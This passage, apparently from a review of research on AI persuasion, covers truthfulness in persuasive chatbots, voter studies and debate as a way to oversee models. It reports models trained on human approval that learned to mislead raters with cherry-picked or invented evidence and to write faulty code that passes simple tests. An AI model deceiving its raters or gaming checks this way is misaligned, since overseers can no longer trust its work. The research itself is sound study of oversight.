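This result fits the idea that information makes the AI persuasive, but the limit changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at the same time. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood.

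The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation either. Judging from the size of the increase, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made more than twice as many. Debaters may choose or explain their claims better than a model that has to keep its replies short.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. If false claims had no effect, including them in the count should have made it a worse predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

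This result is less favourable to honesty than the earlier equation, in which false claims seemed to add little. The difference between 89 and 75 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 13 groups. The two analyses suggest that a false claim may sometimes work as well as a true one, though neither suggests that false claims persuade people more. A persuader under pressure to produce many claims can therefore benefit from not checking them.

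People were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also contributed as much as true ones to people's sense that they had learned something. When listeners cannot spot false claims, the accuracy of a conversation depends mostly on the persuader. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

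The researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A final experiment tested whether the AI could also change what people do. Participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants who talked to it gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The amounts were small, and when participants received another £1 several months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

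### Voters and uneven accuracy

The accuracy of a persuasive model can also depend on which side it argues for. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political video advertisements usually do.

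Facts were important to persuasion. Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, and a model became much less persuasive when the researchers did not let it use facts. The conversations about conspiracy theories also had a weak effect when the model did not use facts.

But in all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right (Nature Asia, 2025), even though they had explicit instructions to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both political studies, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argued that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'".

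A model may have been trained on more reliable material supporting one candidate than the other. Some of its errors may also repeat those of a candidate and their supporters. Part of the difference could come from the fact-checking, if the available sources treat one side's claims more critically. Whatever the cause, the same request for persuasion and truth can produce different levels of accuracy depending on which candidate the model supports. A model's average can hide that difference, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for each side.

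The participants were in a controlled experiment and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia notes that the effects might differ in a real campaign, where people can ignore a chatbot and hear from its opponents.

### Human approval as a training signal

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may reward persuasion without meaning to. This training teaches a model to be correct, but it also teaches the model to seem correct if the people who rate its answers can't recognise a correct one.

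In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the results were correct. People approved of the models' work more often after the models were trained, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong work that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

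The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but their training rewarded them for raters' approval, and misleading the raters was one way to get it.

This resembles the reward model in the political experiments, which also learned from people's reactions without information about whether the replies were true. But Wen and colleagues' questions had correct answers, so the researchers could measure the accuracy of conclusions as well as individual claims. Their training also changed the model itself, while Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model only chose between replies. Repeated training gives a model more opportunity to learn what raters overlook.

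Liang and colleagues and the Old Bailey study found similar behaviour in newer models. The problem depends on how well the judge can check the work, and checking can get harder as a model's answers become more complicated.

### Adding an opponent

One possible solution is to give the judge a second model that argues for the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a story and debated a question about it. One copy argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between the two answers after the debate.

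Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time with the help of debates, compared with 60 percent with no help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. An automatic check also showed the judges whether each quotation appeared in the story, so debaters could not invent one undetected.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them write several arguments and using the one that a model of the judge's preferences scored highest. Almost the same method made the Llama models less accurate in the political experiments, but here it helped judges find the correct answer more often.

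A simple calculation shows why an opponent could make this difference. Suppose a false claim gains the persuader *g* points if nobody exposes it and costs *c* points if the opponent does. If the chance of exposure is *e*, the claim is worth making only when

(1 − *e*) × *g* > *e* × *c*

which is the same as *e* < *g* / (*g* + *c*). If a successful lie gains 4 points and an exposed one costs 12, lying pays only when the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. In a conversation with a single persuader, the chance may be close to zero, since listeners rarely notice false claims. An opponent who also wants to win has a reason to look for them. The most persuasive strategy may then be to make claims that survive criticism, which are more likely to be true.

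An opponent can also help counter paltering. If one debater leaves out an important fact, the other can mention it. This works only if the opponent knows the fact and the judge understands why it matters.

Later experiments suggest that judges benefit when the persuading model has an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about long texts, and the judges became more accurate. When they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judges did not improve. The judges were language models, so it is less certain that people would benefit in the same way.

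Debate helps more with some kinds of question than others. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks the results were mixed. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than in the earlier study.

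Political disagreements are harder still, because even after two debaters correct each other's figures about a tax, the judge may have to decide how to weigh fairness against economic growth, and no text contains the answer. Debate could still make political claims more accurate where there is no correct conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, since every participant heard from only one side.

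The debunking experiments also had a single persuader, but the researchers chose its side in advance, and that side was usually the true one. In the political experiments, the researchers assigned the side regardless of which was better supported. Wen and colleagues' models gained approval for wrong answers as well as right ones.

A model can use false claims to argue for a true conclusion. If developers rewarded a model only for lowering belief that the moon landing was faked, it could earn the reward as easily by inventing a letter from an astronaut as by citing a real photograph. GPT-4 Turbo had no such training when it debunked conspiracy theories, which may be one reason its claims were so accurate. Researchers could test this by training a reward model on debunking conversations and checking whether the replies it chooses contain more false claims.
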